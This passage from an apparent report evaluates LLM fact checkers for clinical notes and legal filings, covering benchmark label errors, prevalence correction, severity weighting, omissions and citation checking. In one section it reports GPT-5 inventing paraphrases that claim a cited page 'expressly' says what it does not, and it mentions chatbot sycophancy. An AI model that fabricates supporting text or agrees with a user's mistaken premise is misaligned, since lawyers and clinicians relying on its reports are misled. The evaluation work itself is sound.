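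Now suppose the annotators never mark a true claim as false but notice only 10 of the 50 errors. The perfect checker still flags all 50, so 40 of its flags count as false alarms and its measured precision is 20%.

Both kinds of mistake occur in real benchmarks. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) collected 1,749 claims from 14 public benchmarks, including some for medicine and law. Four LLMs checked the claims, and three LLM judges assessed the reasoning behind each verdict that differed from the benchmark's label. People then examined the 344 cases in which the reasoning looked sound. The LLM was clearly wrong in only 68 of these cases, the benchmark's label was wrong in 117, and the answer was debatable in the other 159.

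Some of the debatable claims depended on background knowledge, such as whether "United" and the "Red Devils" are the same football club. Others depended on how much rounding is acceptable. Together, the wrong and debatable labels made up 16% of the collection. The true share could be higher, because nobody reviewed the claims where the LLMs agreed with the label.

Cleaning up the labels moved MiniCheck, a small model built for fact checking, from second place to fifth among nine models. The number of claims labeled supported rose from 872 to 897, and the number labeled unsupported fell from 869 to 693, so some of the "missed errors" under the old labels were not errors.

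Cecil and Freedman found the opposite problem, with annotators overlooking errors. They used 541 chatbot answers about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases, divided into short sections. Medical professionals, medical trainees, AI researchers and GPT-5 first looked for errors. Where they disagreed, Cecil and Freedman asked doctors to decide, and separately asked professional fact checkers, who had to find published evidence.

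GPT-5's scores depended enormously on which labels served as the reference, although its verdicts were the same each time.

| Reference labels | GPT-5's precision | GPT-5's recall |
|---|---|---|
| Only sections on which all first annotators agreed | 2% | 83% |
| Disputed sections added, as decided by doctors | 90% | 71% |
| Disputed sections added, as decided by fact checkers | 90% | 80% |

The first annotators agreed unanimously on an error in only six sections. GPT-5 flagged five of these, a recall of 83% (confidence interval 43% to 100%). It also flagged hundreds of other sections, which counted as false alarms until someone reviewed them again. Measured against the later decisions, a typical first annotator had caught only about 20% of the errors. Many of the overlooked errors were serious. The doctors saw a major error in 35% of their initial judgments on the disputed sections.

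The same thing happened with MedExpert, an existing set of medical answers labeled by experts. Cecil and Freedman had doctors review sections that GPT-5 had flagged but that counted as correct under the original labels, and the doctors found errors in 78% of them. The new review used a broader definition of an error, and some of the errors were trivial, so this result doesn't mean that the original experts were careless. The doctors also saw GPT-5's comments before giving their final answer, which may have swayed them. In the main study, comments from GPT-5 or the first annotators changed the verdict from "no error" to "error" in 8% of the doctors' judgments.

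Even then, the reviewers often disagreed. Two doctors judging the same section reached different verdicts in 22 of 114 cases (19%), and two fact checkers did so in 66 of 203 (33%). All these sections were already in dispute, so reviewers probably disagree less on ordinary claims.

In *Decide less, communicate more*, Joseph, Chen and colleagues (2025) doubt that many medical claims have one correct verdict. They gave five clinical experts claims from Reddit's health forums, with ten clinical trial summaries for each claim. After two rounds of practice and discussion, the experts judged a final set of five claims. Their agreement beyond chance was 0.12 on a scale where 1 is perfect. In 20 of the 25 judgments, they found no relevant trial among the ten.

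One claim was that pineapple juice helps with sinus problems by reducing inflammation. The person who posted it didn't say how quickly it would work. Joseph and colleagues argue that experts could disagree even if the timing were clear. Suppose the claim meant relief within a few days, which they consider false. One expert might call this a minor inaccuracy because the juice may help a little over time, while another might call it a dangerous falsehood because it could keep someone from getting proper treatment. The experts often accepted each other's explanations but still chose different labels. Joseph and colleagues conclude that a medical fact checker should ask the user questions and explain the evidence instead of just giving a verdict.

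The argument is strongest for vague claims by laypeople, and it was tested on only five claims. It is much weaker for a statement such as "the guideline recommends one year of trastuzumab", which can be settled by checking a specific document. Many claims in clinical notes and legal briefs can be settled this way, but not "the patient is responding well" or "the court was skeptical of this argument". A careful study would report how often its experts disagreed before discussing a case, and the checker's recall under each expert's labels.

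### Planted errors and balanced benchmarks

Many researchers plant the errors themselves so that they don't have to search for missed ones. If they insert 100 errors, they know there are at least 100 to find. Liu and colleagues did this when testing legal checkers, and Farrow and colleagues did it with medical answers.

Planted errors may be easier or harder to catch than natural ones. An LLM asked to insert an error usually starts from a correct statement, but an error it makes unprompted may come from a misconception that the checker shares. If so, recall on planted errors will overestimate recall on natural ones. Planted errors can also be hard to spot. In Cecil and Freedman's data, 140 of the 541 answers came from a model instructed to include an error, and GPT-5 and all the first annotators missed 35 sections that apparently contained a planted error.

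The text around a planted error can contain natural errors that nobody has labeled. If a checker flags one of these, the flag is counted as a false alarm, so measured precision may be too low.

Benchmarks also tend to contain a far higher share of false claims than real text does. Seo and colleagues deliberately made half their claims unsupported, which gives enough errors to measure recall well. The table shows how the share of false claims affects the scores of one checker with 80% recall and 95% specificity.

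| Score | 50% of claims false | 5% false | 1% false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Specificity | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Balanced accuracy | 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Precision | 94% | 46% | 14% |
| F1 | 86% | 58% | 24% |
| Accuracy | 87.5% | 94% | 95% |
| Residual error rate | 17% | 1.1% | 0.2% |

A precision of 94% on a balanced benchmark would fall to 46% in a hospital where 5% of claims are false. The table's figures are based on recall and specificity staying the same outside the benchmark, but benchmarks often leave out difficult kinds of claims. Before balancing their set, Seo and colleagues removed about 45% of the examples, mostly because the statement was too unclear to verify without its context, and a few because it copied the source almost word for word. A checker in a law firm or clinic has to handle such statements, and its recall and specificity on them could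 be quite different.

### Correcting an error rate that a checker reports

A hospital might want to use a checker to estimate how many false claims its AI-written notes contain. The share of claims flagged is a poor estimate because it includes false alarms and leaves out missed errors. If recall and specificity are known, however, the hospital can correct for both. The share flagged is

share flagged = error prevalence × recall + (1 − error prevalence) × (1 − specificity).

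Solving for the error prevalence gives the Rogan–Gladen formula, which its inventors published in 1978 for medical screening:

error prevalence = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1).

Suppose the checker flags 730 of 10,000 claims, or 7.3%, and has a recall of 70% and a specificity of 96%. The estimated error prevalence is (0.073 + 0.96 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.96 − 1) = 0.033 / 0.66, or 5%. By that estimate, about 500 claims are false, and the checker flagged 350 of them and missed 150. The other 380 flags are false alarms.

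*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the formula to LLMs that grade other LLMs' answers. It shows that an uncorrected rate is too high when the true rate is low and too low when the true rate is high. For the hospital's checker, missed errors and false alarms cancel out at an error prevalence of about 12%.

The correction also works when the share of false claims differs between the test and real use. The hospital could measure recall and specificity on a balanced set and apply them to notes in which errors are rare. This requires the checker to have the same recall and specificity on both, which is doubtful if the test errors were planted.

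When errors are rare, the estimated error prevalence depends heavily on the checker's specificity. The same 730 flags would imply a prevalence of 7.8% if the true specificity were 98% instead of 96%, but only 0.5% if it were 93%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) found the same pattern in content moderation, where false alarms cause most of the bias when violations are rare.

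The hospital therefore needs to know how uncertain its recall and specificity are. In the notation of this example, Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected estimate as

[s(1 − s)/n + q² × r(1 − r)/m₁ + (1 − q)² × c(1 − c)/m₀] / (r + c − 1)²,

where s is the share flagged among n claims, q is the estimated error prevalence, r is recall and c is specificity. The labeled test set contains m₁ false claims and m₀ true ones.

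If the hospital had measured recall on 100 false claims and specificity on 100 true ones, the 95% interval for its error prevalence would run from 0% to about 11%. With 1,000 true claims and the same 100 false ones, the interval would narrow to about 3% to 7%. Lee and colleagues suggest labeling a small pilot set first, then labeling more of whichever class adds more uncertainty to the prevalence estimate. When errors are rare, that is usually the true claims. Estimating recall more precisely, however, requires more false claims.

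Small test sets can produce impossible results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied the correction to recommendations from a film catalog and estimated specificity from only three labels. Three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the formula also gives unstable estimates when the checker is barely better than chance. Recall and specificity then add up to only slightly more than 1, so the denominator is close to zero.

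*Catching One in Five* (2026) examines an LLM that looked for defects in conversations between customers and AI agents and recognized only about 20% of the known defect types. If a checker with a recall that low reported defects in 10% of cases, the true rate could be from 29% to 56%, depending on its specificity. The paper offers this as a rough illustration, since recognizing 20% of defect types is not the same as catching 20% of defects. If such a checker reported no defects, the result would put no useful limit on the true rate, and someone would have to read a sample of the conversations to estimate it.

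## Weighing missed errors and false alarms in medicine

Even with an accurate count of missed errors, a hospital can't tell how much harm they could do, because recall counts every error equally. For example, patients with arthritis take methotrexate once a week, so a discharge summary that says "once a day" could kill one, but a summary that gives a drug's brand name instead of its generic name is unlikely to hurt anyone.

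### What a checker has to compare

The table sorts seven kinds of medical error roughly from easiest to hardest to catch. The examples are invented.

| Error | Example | Possible harm | What the checker must compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose | The prescription says methotrexate once a week, but the note says once a day | Fatal poisoning | Drug, amount, unit and frequency with the prescription |
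| Dropped negation | The patient denies chest pain, but the note records chest pain | Needless tests or a wrong diagnosis | Whether the source affirms or denies the symptom |
| Invented finding | The note of a telephone call says "lungs clear" | False reassurance | The finding with the whole source, to establish that nothing supports it |
| Wrong time order | A rash appeared before the first dose of amoxicillin, but the note says after | Doctors avoid penicillin for no reason | The dates of both events |
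| Outdated guidance | An answer tells healthy people over 60 to start daily aspirin, as some older guidelines did | Bleeding | The advice with the guideline now in force |
| Missed contraindication | An answer suggests sumatriptan for migraine to someone who has had a heart attack | Reduced blood flow to the heart | The advice with both the patient's history and the drug label |
| Omission | The patient reports a severe penicillin allergy, but the note leaves it out | A life-threatening reaction | Every important fact in the consultation with the note |

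Small numerical errors are common, even though a wrong dose should be easy to catch by checking one line of the prescription. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, wrong numerical thresholds made up 42% of the 59 distinct errors that experts confirmed. Another 24% misstated the strength or logic of a recommendation. Only 10% were invented attributions, which the paper describes as the most dangerous kind.

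Outdated guidance is harder to catch because it still sounds plausible (He, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *MedFact*). A checker will mark an outdated claim as supported if its own collection contains the old guideline.

The harm an error can do depends on the fact it changes as well as on its type. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians rated errors in AI-drafted notes from 0 (negligible risk) to 5 (serious and imminent risk). Calling an electrocardiogram an echocardiogram got a 2, while wrongly stating that the patient had diabetes got a 4. One wrong word can be enough to risk harm, as in a summary described in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* that changed a patient's narrowed heart valve from "moderate" to "severe". In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter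 summaries*, reviewers found summaries that reported a positive result on HINTS, a bedside test for stroke in dizzy patients, when the result was negative.

### How serious the errors in clinical notes are

Three studies had doctors grade both hallucinations and omissions by severity. The largest is *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025). An LLM wrote up 25 mock consultations under 18 set-ups, and 50 doctors compared the resulting 450 notes with the transcripts, sentence by sentence. Two doctors reviewed each note, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. An error was "major" if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

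In *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025) played eight acted consultations to seven commercial AI scribes. Four doctors rated each error from 1 (not relevant) to 5 (fatal). In the third study, *Quality of Clinical Notes*, physicians rated drafts from their own real visits. The table counts major errors and errors with an average rating of at least 4 as serious.

| | Asgari and colleagues | Draper and colleagues | *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* |
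|---|---|---|---|
| Notes reviewed | 450 | 56 | 356 |
| Hallucinations | 1.47% of note sentences | 7.8% of errors | In 11.5% of notes |
| Share of hallucinations that were serious | 44% | 19% | 22% |
| Omissions | 3.45% of transcript sentences | 83.8% of errors | In 18% of notes |
| Share of omissions that were serious | 17% | 5% | 11% |
| Omissions as a share of all serious errors | 77% | 60% | 30% |

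In all three studies, a hallucination was at least twice as likely as an omission to be serious. But omissions were so common in the first two that they still accounted for most of the serious errors. Asgari and colleagues' reviewers found 84 major hallucinations and 286 major omissions. A checker that checked only the statements in the notes could catch every major hallucination and still miss 77% of the major errors.

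The share may be lower in the third study because its physicians judged the drafts without a transcript, typically a few hours after the visit, and may have forgotten some of what the note left out. The rates in the first study also depend on the set-up. One of its 18 set-ups, in which the LLM listed the facts before writing the note, produced 25 of the 84 major hallucinations. For comparison, Asgari and colleagues cite estimates that notes written by people contain at least one error and four omissions on average.

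Omissions also outnumbered hallucinations in a study of a somewhat newer model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?*, Grolleau and colleagues (2026) found omissions in 25 of 100 clinical summaries and hallucinations in 2. Only one summary had the potential to cause moderate harm.

### Recall by severity

Suppose the 50 false claims in the running example consist of 10 wrong doses, 15 wrong dates and 25 harmless slips in wording. Two checkers each flag 25 of them and raise no false alarms, so both have a precision of 100% and a recall of 50%.

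| | False claims | Checker A flags | A's recall | Checker B flags | B's recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong doses (severity 4) | 10 | 1 | 10% | 9 | 90% |
| Wrong dates (severity 3) | 15 | 7 | 47% | 7 | 47% |
| Harmless wording (severity 2) | 25 | 17 | 68% | 9 | 36% |
| All | 50 | 25 | 50% | 25 | 50% |

Checker A lets nine wrong doses through, and checker B lets one through. No score in the confusion matrix can tell them apart.

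A severity-weighted recall can:

severity-weighted recall = total weight of the errors flagged / total weight of all errors.

Draper and colleagues devised two sets of weights for comparing scribes, and both would work here. The linear weight is the severity rating, w. The exponential weight is eʷ − e, which gives 4.67 for a negligible error (w = 2), 51.9 for a very relevant one (w = 4) and 146 for a fatal one (w = 5). One fatal error counts as much as 31 negligible ones under the exponential weights, compared with two and a half under the linear weights.

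With linear weights, checker A has a recall of 44% and checker B 56%. With exponential weights, A has 28% and B 70%. B scores higher either way, but the size of its lead depends on the choice of weighting curve, which is hard to justify. Draper and colleagues acknowledge that exponential weighting is uncommon in medicine. Reporting recall separately for each severity class requires no weights and lets a pharmacist see immediately that checker A misses nine in ten wrong doses.

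However, the most important class is often the smallest. Checker B's 90% comes from only 10 wrong doses, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 60% to 98%. Since one claim in 100 contains a wrong dose here, a test with 100 wrong doses would need about 10,000 claims, unless the researchers added some wrong doses deliberately.

Severity grades also have to be consistent. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), two leading models graded the importance of the same details, and their agreement beyond chance was only 0.18. A different pair of models, grading a different set of details with a written rubric, reached 0.66. Two clinicians regraded separate samples with the rubric, matching the original rubric grade in 25 of 32 cases and never differing by more than one grade.

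### Finding what the note leaves out

Fox and colleagues also tested whether LLMs can spot omissions. They started with notes that contained every important fact from the consultation, then made a flawed copy of each note by deleting, adding or altering one fact. An LLM judged both versions against the transcript in eight test designs that varied the instructions, answer format and number of votes.

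When the flawed note had an added or altered fact, the judges ranked the correct note higher in 79% to 94% of pairs, counting a tie as half. When it had an omission, they did so in only 50% to 63% of pairs, and chance would give 50%. The best design ranked the correct note higher in 68% of pairs with a critical omission and 57% of pairs with a peripheral one, which is far from reliable in either case. When given a single note without a correct copy for comparison, this design flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the complete ones.

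Performance improved when the LLM first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One version flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the complete notes. Another, which did everything in a single request, flagged 36.9% and 6.2%.

That is progress, but the better version still misses nearly two thirds of the notes with omissions. If 180 of 1,000 notes had an omission, the share that physicians found in *Quality of Clinical Notes*, the better version would flag about 66 of them and miss the other 114. It would also flag about 51 complete notes. Performance in a clinic could be quite different, since the benchmark's thresholds did not carry over to notes from real commercial scribes. Neither version could reliably detect the deletion of a fact that the note repeated under another heading.

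*OmitEHR* (2026) describes a system that ranks possible omissions in summaries of hospital stays. Two clinicians reviewed its top ten candidates for each of 25 AI-written summaries. At least one clinician considered the omission clinically meaningful for 56.4% of the candidates, and both did for 28.4%. For a comparison system built on GPT-5-mini, the figures were 33.2% and 6.8%. These figures measure precision, since the clinicians reviewed only omissions that a system had proposed. The gap between 56.4% and 28.4% shows how much clinicians can differ over what a summary should include.

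### Errors in reasoning

Some false statements are hard to catch because each fact behind them is correct. Suppose an answer contains three claims:

1. The patient developed a dry cough in February.
2. The patient started taking lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, in March.
3. The lisinopril caused the cough.

The record supports the first two claims. A checker that looks up the third will find that lisinopril often causes a dry cough, and may well mark the claim as supported. To catch the error, the checker has to detect that the cough started before the lisinopril.

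Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, found that step-by-step prompting and web search reduced hallucinations but did not eliminate them. They attribute 64% to 72% of the remaining hallucinations to failures of causal or temporal reasoning rather than gaps in knowledge. They count any misleading medical content as a hallucination. They had physicians annotate answers about published case reports, and one of the three tasks was to put events in chronological order. A study like this will naturally find more reasoning errors than a study of note-taking.

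In Asgari and colleagues' notes, 43% of the hallucinations were fabrications, 30% involved negation, and only 10% concerned causes. The mix of errors was very different in *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025), where an LLM judged whether patients' medicines were safe. Of 178 failures, 25 (14%) were factual. The rest were failures to reason about the situation, such as acting too confidently (51 cases) or following a standard protocol without adjusting it for the patient (49).

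Looking up individual claims suits AI scribes better than AI systems that recommend treatment, because a guideline may support a recommendation in general even when that recommendation is wrong for the particular patient.

Checkers can also reason badly about their evidence. A clinical trial often leads to several publications, and a second paper about the same patients does not independently confirm the first. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, tested whether LLMs make this distinction. One claim they used was that the drug erenumab reduces migraine frequency. The model first received the main report of the STRIVE trial, then either a later analysis of STRIVE or the report of a separate trial, ARISE.

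OpenAI's GPT-5.5 picked out the independent trial in all ten attempts when asked directly. But when it weighed the evidence for the claim in a separate request, it counted the second STRIVE paper as independent confirmation in all five attempts. The same happened with two other drug claims. GPT-5.5 did recognize exact repeats of a passage, so the problem was specific to different papers from one trial.

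This mistake makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The verdict on the claim may still be right, because erenumab may well work, but a checker that makes this mistake could also approve a false claim that "two independent trials" found a benefit. In each of two further cases, telling GPT-5.5 to group the papers by trial reduced the error from four attempts in five to none, and the model still credited the trials that really were independent. The same instruction didn't help two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B. Krishna and colleagues selected only 14 clinical cases, so their results don't show how often the problem occurs in practice.

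### Checkers that flag too much

A checker with high recall and low precision catches most errors but also flags many correct statements. He et al. tested 20 LLMs on 2,116 Chinese medical texts, half of which contained one error. The models had to decide whether each text was correct, at first without any sources. The best model had an F1 of 71%, compared with an average of 75% for three medical professionals. A program that flagged every text would have scored 67%.

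Because the test is balanced, the published precision and recall also reveal how many correct texts each model flagged.

| Checker | Precision | Recall | Correct texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags every text | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 55% | 91% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-R1, several agents debate | 53% | 96% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1, agents collaborate on harder texts (MDAgents) | 54% | 98% | 83% |
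| DeepSeek-R1 with retrieved texts | 64% | 87% | 49% |
| XiaoYi, a medical model | 67% | 76% | 38% |
| XiaoYi with retrieved texts | 72% | 78% | 31% |

He et al. call this tendency "over-criticism". They suggest that debate makes it worse because an agent adds to the discussion by proposing a new error but not by agreeing. Making a model reason longer without new information also led it to invent errors.

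The false alarm rates are probably higher than they would be on ordinary texts, because He and colleagues removed every text that all seven of their screening models judged correctly. The benefit of retrieval is probably overstated too, because the retrieved texts came from the same collection as the test. When DeepSeek-R1 was given medical journals and guidelines instead, it had higher precision in locating errors than it did without sources, but its recall fell from 76% to 71%.

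An over-critical checker can still be useful. If 50 of 1,000 texts contained an error, the MDAgents version would pass about 164 texts, and only about one of those would be wrong. Its error rate among passed texts would be 0.7%, compared with 1.8% for DeepSeek-R1 alone. But someone would have to review the other 836 texts, only 49 of which contain an error. A hospital might accept that for chemotherapy orders, since it would want a pharmacist to read nearly all of them anyway, but the extra review would be hard to justify for routine letters.

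Better sources can reduce a checker's false alarms without reducing its other alerts. In *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, an LLM reviewed 213 prescriptions and raised 101 alerts, 42 of which were hallucinated. Nineteen of these gave wrong dosing advice, and 16 warned of drug interactions that the package insert doesn't mention. When the researchers supplied information from the inserts, hallucinated alerts fell to 10 and other alerts rose from 59 to 84. False alarms can be dangerous here because a pharmacist who trusted one might change a correct dose.

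Agreement between checks can also help sort the flags. In the cardiology study, 56% of the distinct claims flagged under all four retrieval methods were real errors, compared with 26% of those flagged under only one. A reviewer could start with the unanimous flags, but would miss 28 of the 59 errors by stopping there.

### When a checker rewrites a true claim

If a checker rewrites the claims it flags, a false alarm can turn a true claim into a false one. This happened to 17% of the true claims that Vladika and colleagues' system flagged in the tumor board cases. That is probably a single claim, since the published scores imply only about six false alarms in that set. It didn't happen in their other three question sets.

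On those cases, the system helped far more individual claims than it harmed. It correctly flagged roughly 30 false claims, and rewriting improved 97% of them. Vladika and colleagues had favored recall over precision because they expected the rewriting step to dismiss false alarms, and it mostly did. On the validation set, rewriting did not make any true claim false, but it still made 8% of the answers worse.

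Whether automatic rewriting is worthwhile depends on the error prevalence. For N claims,

errors removed = N × q × r × g,

errors added = N × (1 − q) × (1 − c) × f,

where q is the error prevalence, r is recall and c is specificity. The share of correctly flagged claims that rewriting fixes is g, and the share of false alarms that it turns into false claims is f.

Suppose a checker has a recall of 50% and a specificity of 96%. It fixes 97% of the errors it flags, but it also rewrites 17% of the correct claims it wrongly flags into false ones. In 1,000 claims, it would have these effects.

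| Claims false before checking | Errors removed | Errors added | Net change in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24 | 6 | 18 fewer |
| 1% | 5 | 7 | 2 more |

This checker would add more errors than it removed at an error prevalence below about 1.4%. With a specificity of 99%, the break-even prevalence would be about 0.35%. A system that improves error-filled answers could therefore make accurate notes slightly worse.

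These totals also count every error equally. Removing 24 harmless wording errors would not make up for adding one wrong dose, especially since the new dose would appear as checked text with no warning. If the system flagged the claim and left the original wording, a clinician could still compare it with the prescription.

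## Weighing missed errors and false alarms in law

In law, a missed error can lose a client the case and get the lawyer who signed the filing fined or suspended. Checkers are much more likely to catch some types of error than others. The table lists six types that turn up in legal filings.

| Error | Example | What it takes to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented case | A brief cites *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, which ChatGPT made up | Looking up the citation |
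| False quotation | A brief puts quotation marks around words that appear nowhere in the opinion | Searching the text of the opinion |
| Misdescribed case | A brief cites a real case for something the court did not hold | Reading the opinion |
| Overturned or amended law | A brief relies on a decision that a higher court later reversed | Looking up the later history in a citator, then reading whether the reversal affects the point |
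| Wrong jurisdiction | A brief cites federal law on a question that state law governs | Looking up which court decided the case, then working out whose law applies |
| Omitted contrary authority | A brief leaves out a binding decision against the client | Searching for cases that the brief doesn't mention |

A database lookup can settle whether a case exists, but it can only help with overturned law and wrong jurisdictions, where someone still has to make a legal judgment. A speaker quoted by the ABA Journal warned that AI tools might offer case law that applies in San Antonio but not in El Paso. A lookup would confirm that such a case is real and comes from Texas, but someone would still have to judge whether it applies in El Paso.

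Software that checks quotations against court opinions relies on quotation marks to find them. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who removed fabricated quotation marks from a brief but left the false statements of law in place. The edited brief would pass a quotation checker. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a case in federal court in Oregon, lawyers deleted fake cases but kept the propositions those cases supported. The court called this a coverup, according to Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data. A flagged citation is therefore also a reason to check the statement it supports.

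Legal briefs can omit relevant authority, just as clinical notes can omit relevant information. The American Bar Association's (ABA) Model Rule 3.3 requires lawyers to disclose controlling authority that they know to be directly adverse to their client's position, if the other side hasn't. A checker that only verifies the citations in a brief won't detect a missing case.

### What a lookup tool misses

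Suppose a set of filings contains 100 defective citations. Forty refer to invented cases, and 60 refer to real cases that the filings misdescribe or that are out of date. A lookup tool that flags all 40 invented cases and nothing else has 100% precision and 40% recall.

That 40% recall is an average of 100% for invented cases and 0% for every other kind of defect. A better database would not improve it. The vendor could truthfully advertise that the tool catches every fake case, but a firm that relied on the tool would still file the other 60 defective citations.

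Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, gives some idea of the real proportions. It covers decisions in which a court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material, plus a few with alleged but unconfirmed AI use. Robert reported the latest count, 2,334 cases, in November 2026. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) used the October version, which had 2,203. In 933 of those (42%), someone had cited a real authority for a proposition it does not support.

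This is a share of court matters, not of citations, and one matter can involve several types of error. Some entries also count individual items. For *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case that made the problem famous, Charlotin lists 10 fabricated items of case law, 1 false quotation and 7 misrepresentations. For *Coomer v. Lindell*, in which the lawyer had used seven AI tools, he lists 4 fabricated items, 2 false quotations and 5 misrepresentations. A perfect lookup tool would have had a recall of 56% in the first case and 36% in the second. Two cases are too few to generalize from, but they suggest that the hypothetical 40% is realistic.

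The database probably overstates the share of invented cases, because misdescribed cases are easier to overlook. In a February 2026 opinion quoted in *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026), the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit also noted a shift, observing that the problem now often takes the form of false quotes or misstated law. Overturned law also appears in the database, for example in Charlotin's entry for *Tolbert v. State*, a Georgia appeal from January 2026. The falling number of new cases in 2026 is thus good evidence that fewer invented cases reach the courts, but weak evidence about the other types of error.

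The hypothetical also unrealistically assumes no false alarms. Liu and colleagues extracted 27,949 distinct citations from federal appellate briefs filed before ChatGPT existed. CourtListener, the Free Law Project's free database, had no match for 2,854 of them, about 10%. Most of these used the private numbering of Westlaw or Lexis, the two main commercial databases. If four of a brief's 100 citations were invented, a tool that flagged everything missing from CourtListener would flag those four and about ten real ones, giving it a precision of around 29%.

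### How well AI checkers read cases

To catch the other 60 citations, a checker has to read. Liu and colleagues' benchmark shows how much recall varies by type of error.

| Error | GPT-5 agent | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Citation that doesn't exist | 100% | 94% |
| Name and citation of two different cases | 100% | 84% |
| Altered quotation | 95% | 72% |
| Misstated holding | 83% | 66% |
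| Wrong page | 53% | 4% |

The misstated holdings are better evidence than most planted errors, because more than half came from an earlier study in which LLMs described real cases in their own words. Recall for wrong pages is low partly because about a fifth of the opinions that the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers, which are often available only from Westlaw or Lexis.

In 37% of the missed errors that Liu and colleagues examined, the GPT-5 agent had used up its 30 steps before verifying the citation. In another 31%, it made a mistake such as stopping early. Recall could easily be worse on a whole brief, since the test excerpts had a median of two citations and the longest brief in the collection had more than 1,000. But the agent also found more than ten citation errors that human lawyers had made in the original briefs.

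*Is this Citation on Point?* gives the model the cited text, so access is not a problem. The 14 model configurations it tested caught 93% to 100% of errors when the researchers substituted an unrelated case. When the substitute was another case cited in the same opinion, they caught 74% to 93%. When only the page was wrong, they caught 37% to 61% in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs.

The models tended to accept a wrong page if it was on the same topic. In one passage quoting a court on when investors can sue over optimistic statements, the researchers changed the cited page from 364 to 371, which describes competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and made up a paraphrase to support its verdict. In about two thirds of the wrong-page errors that it missed, GPT-5 wrote that the page "expressly" or "explicitly" stated something that wasn't there. A lawyer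 who read the explanation but not the page would probably be reassured. Many of these errors involved quotations, and in 92% of those the quoted words did not appear on the cited page, so an ordinary text search would have caught most of them.

Telling the models to check the page itself raised both recall and false alarms. Suppose that the 100 defective citations are spread among 2,000 citations and that the 60 real cases are as hard to catch as wrong pages in court opinions. The lookup tool runs first, and a model then checks the citations that pass.

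| Check after the lookup | Caught, out of 60 | Sound citations flagged, out of 1,900 | Overall precision | Overall recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 100% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22 | 78 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, told to check the page | 31 | 97 | 42% | 71% |
| GPT-5.4 with high reasoning | 36 | 249 | 23% | 76% |
| GPT-5.4 with high reasoning, told to check the page | 44 | 371 | 18% | 84% |

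The residual error rate falls from 3.1% with the lookup alone to about 1% with the last option, but the last option produces 371 false alarms. Newer models may do better. However well a model does this task, though, catching outdated law requires a citator, because the page of an overturned opinion still supports the sentence that cites it.

### Commercial research tools

Many lawyers would expect a paid legal research tool to avoid these errors. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Hallucination-Free?*, a preregistered study. They put more than 200 legal questions to three products that retrieve legal documents before answering. The questions included general research problems, questions about a particular jurisdiction or period, and questions with a false premise.

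The study counted an answer as hallucinated if it was wrong or cited a source that did not support it. An answer was incomplete if the tool refused to respond or gave no valid authority for a correct statement. Incomplete answers counted as neither accurate nor hallucinated but stayed in the total.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
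| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | About 20% | Over 60% | 17% | Over 40% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI have the same published hallucination rate of 17%, but Ask Practical Law AI's complete answers were about twice as likely to be hallucinated. Its risk per question was that low only because it so often failed to give a full answer, much as Amazon's tool achieved its high soundness.

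Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw and Practical Law, replied that its own tests had found about 90% accuracy on the kinds of questions its customers ask. It also objected that the first version of the study had tested Practical Law's tool instead of Westlaw's, and the researchers added Westlaw's once they had access. LexisNexis said it had promised that its linked citations were real, not that its answers were perfect. Both replies have some merit, since questions with false premises are harder than average and a linked citation can be real without supporting the answer. But a lawyer who read "hallucination-free" in an advertisement could easily have expected the tool to handle false premises correctly and to cite sources that supported its answers.

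False premises matter in checking as well as research. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) reports that one study listed sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a mistaken user, as one of four main types of error. A lawyer who asks a chatbot to confirm that a case supports an argument risks this error.

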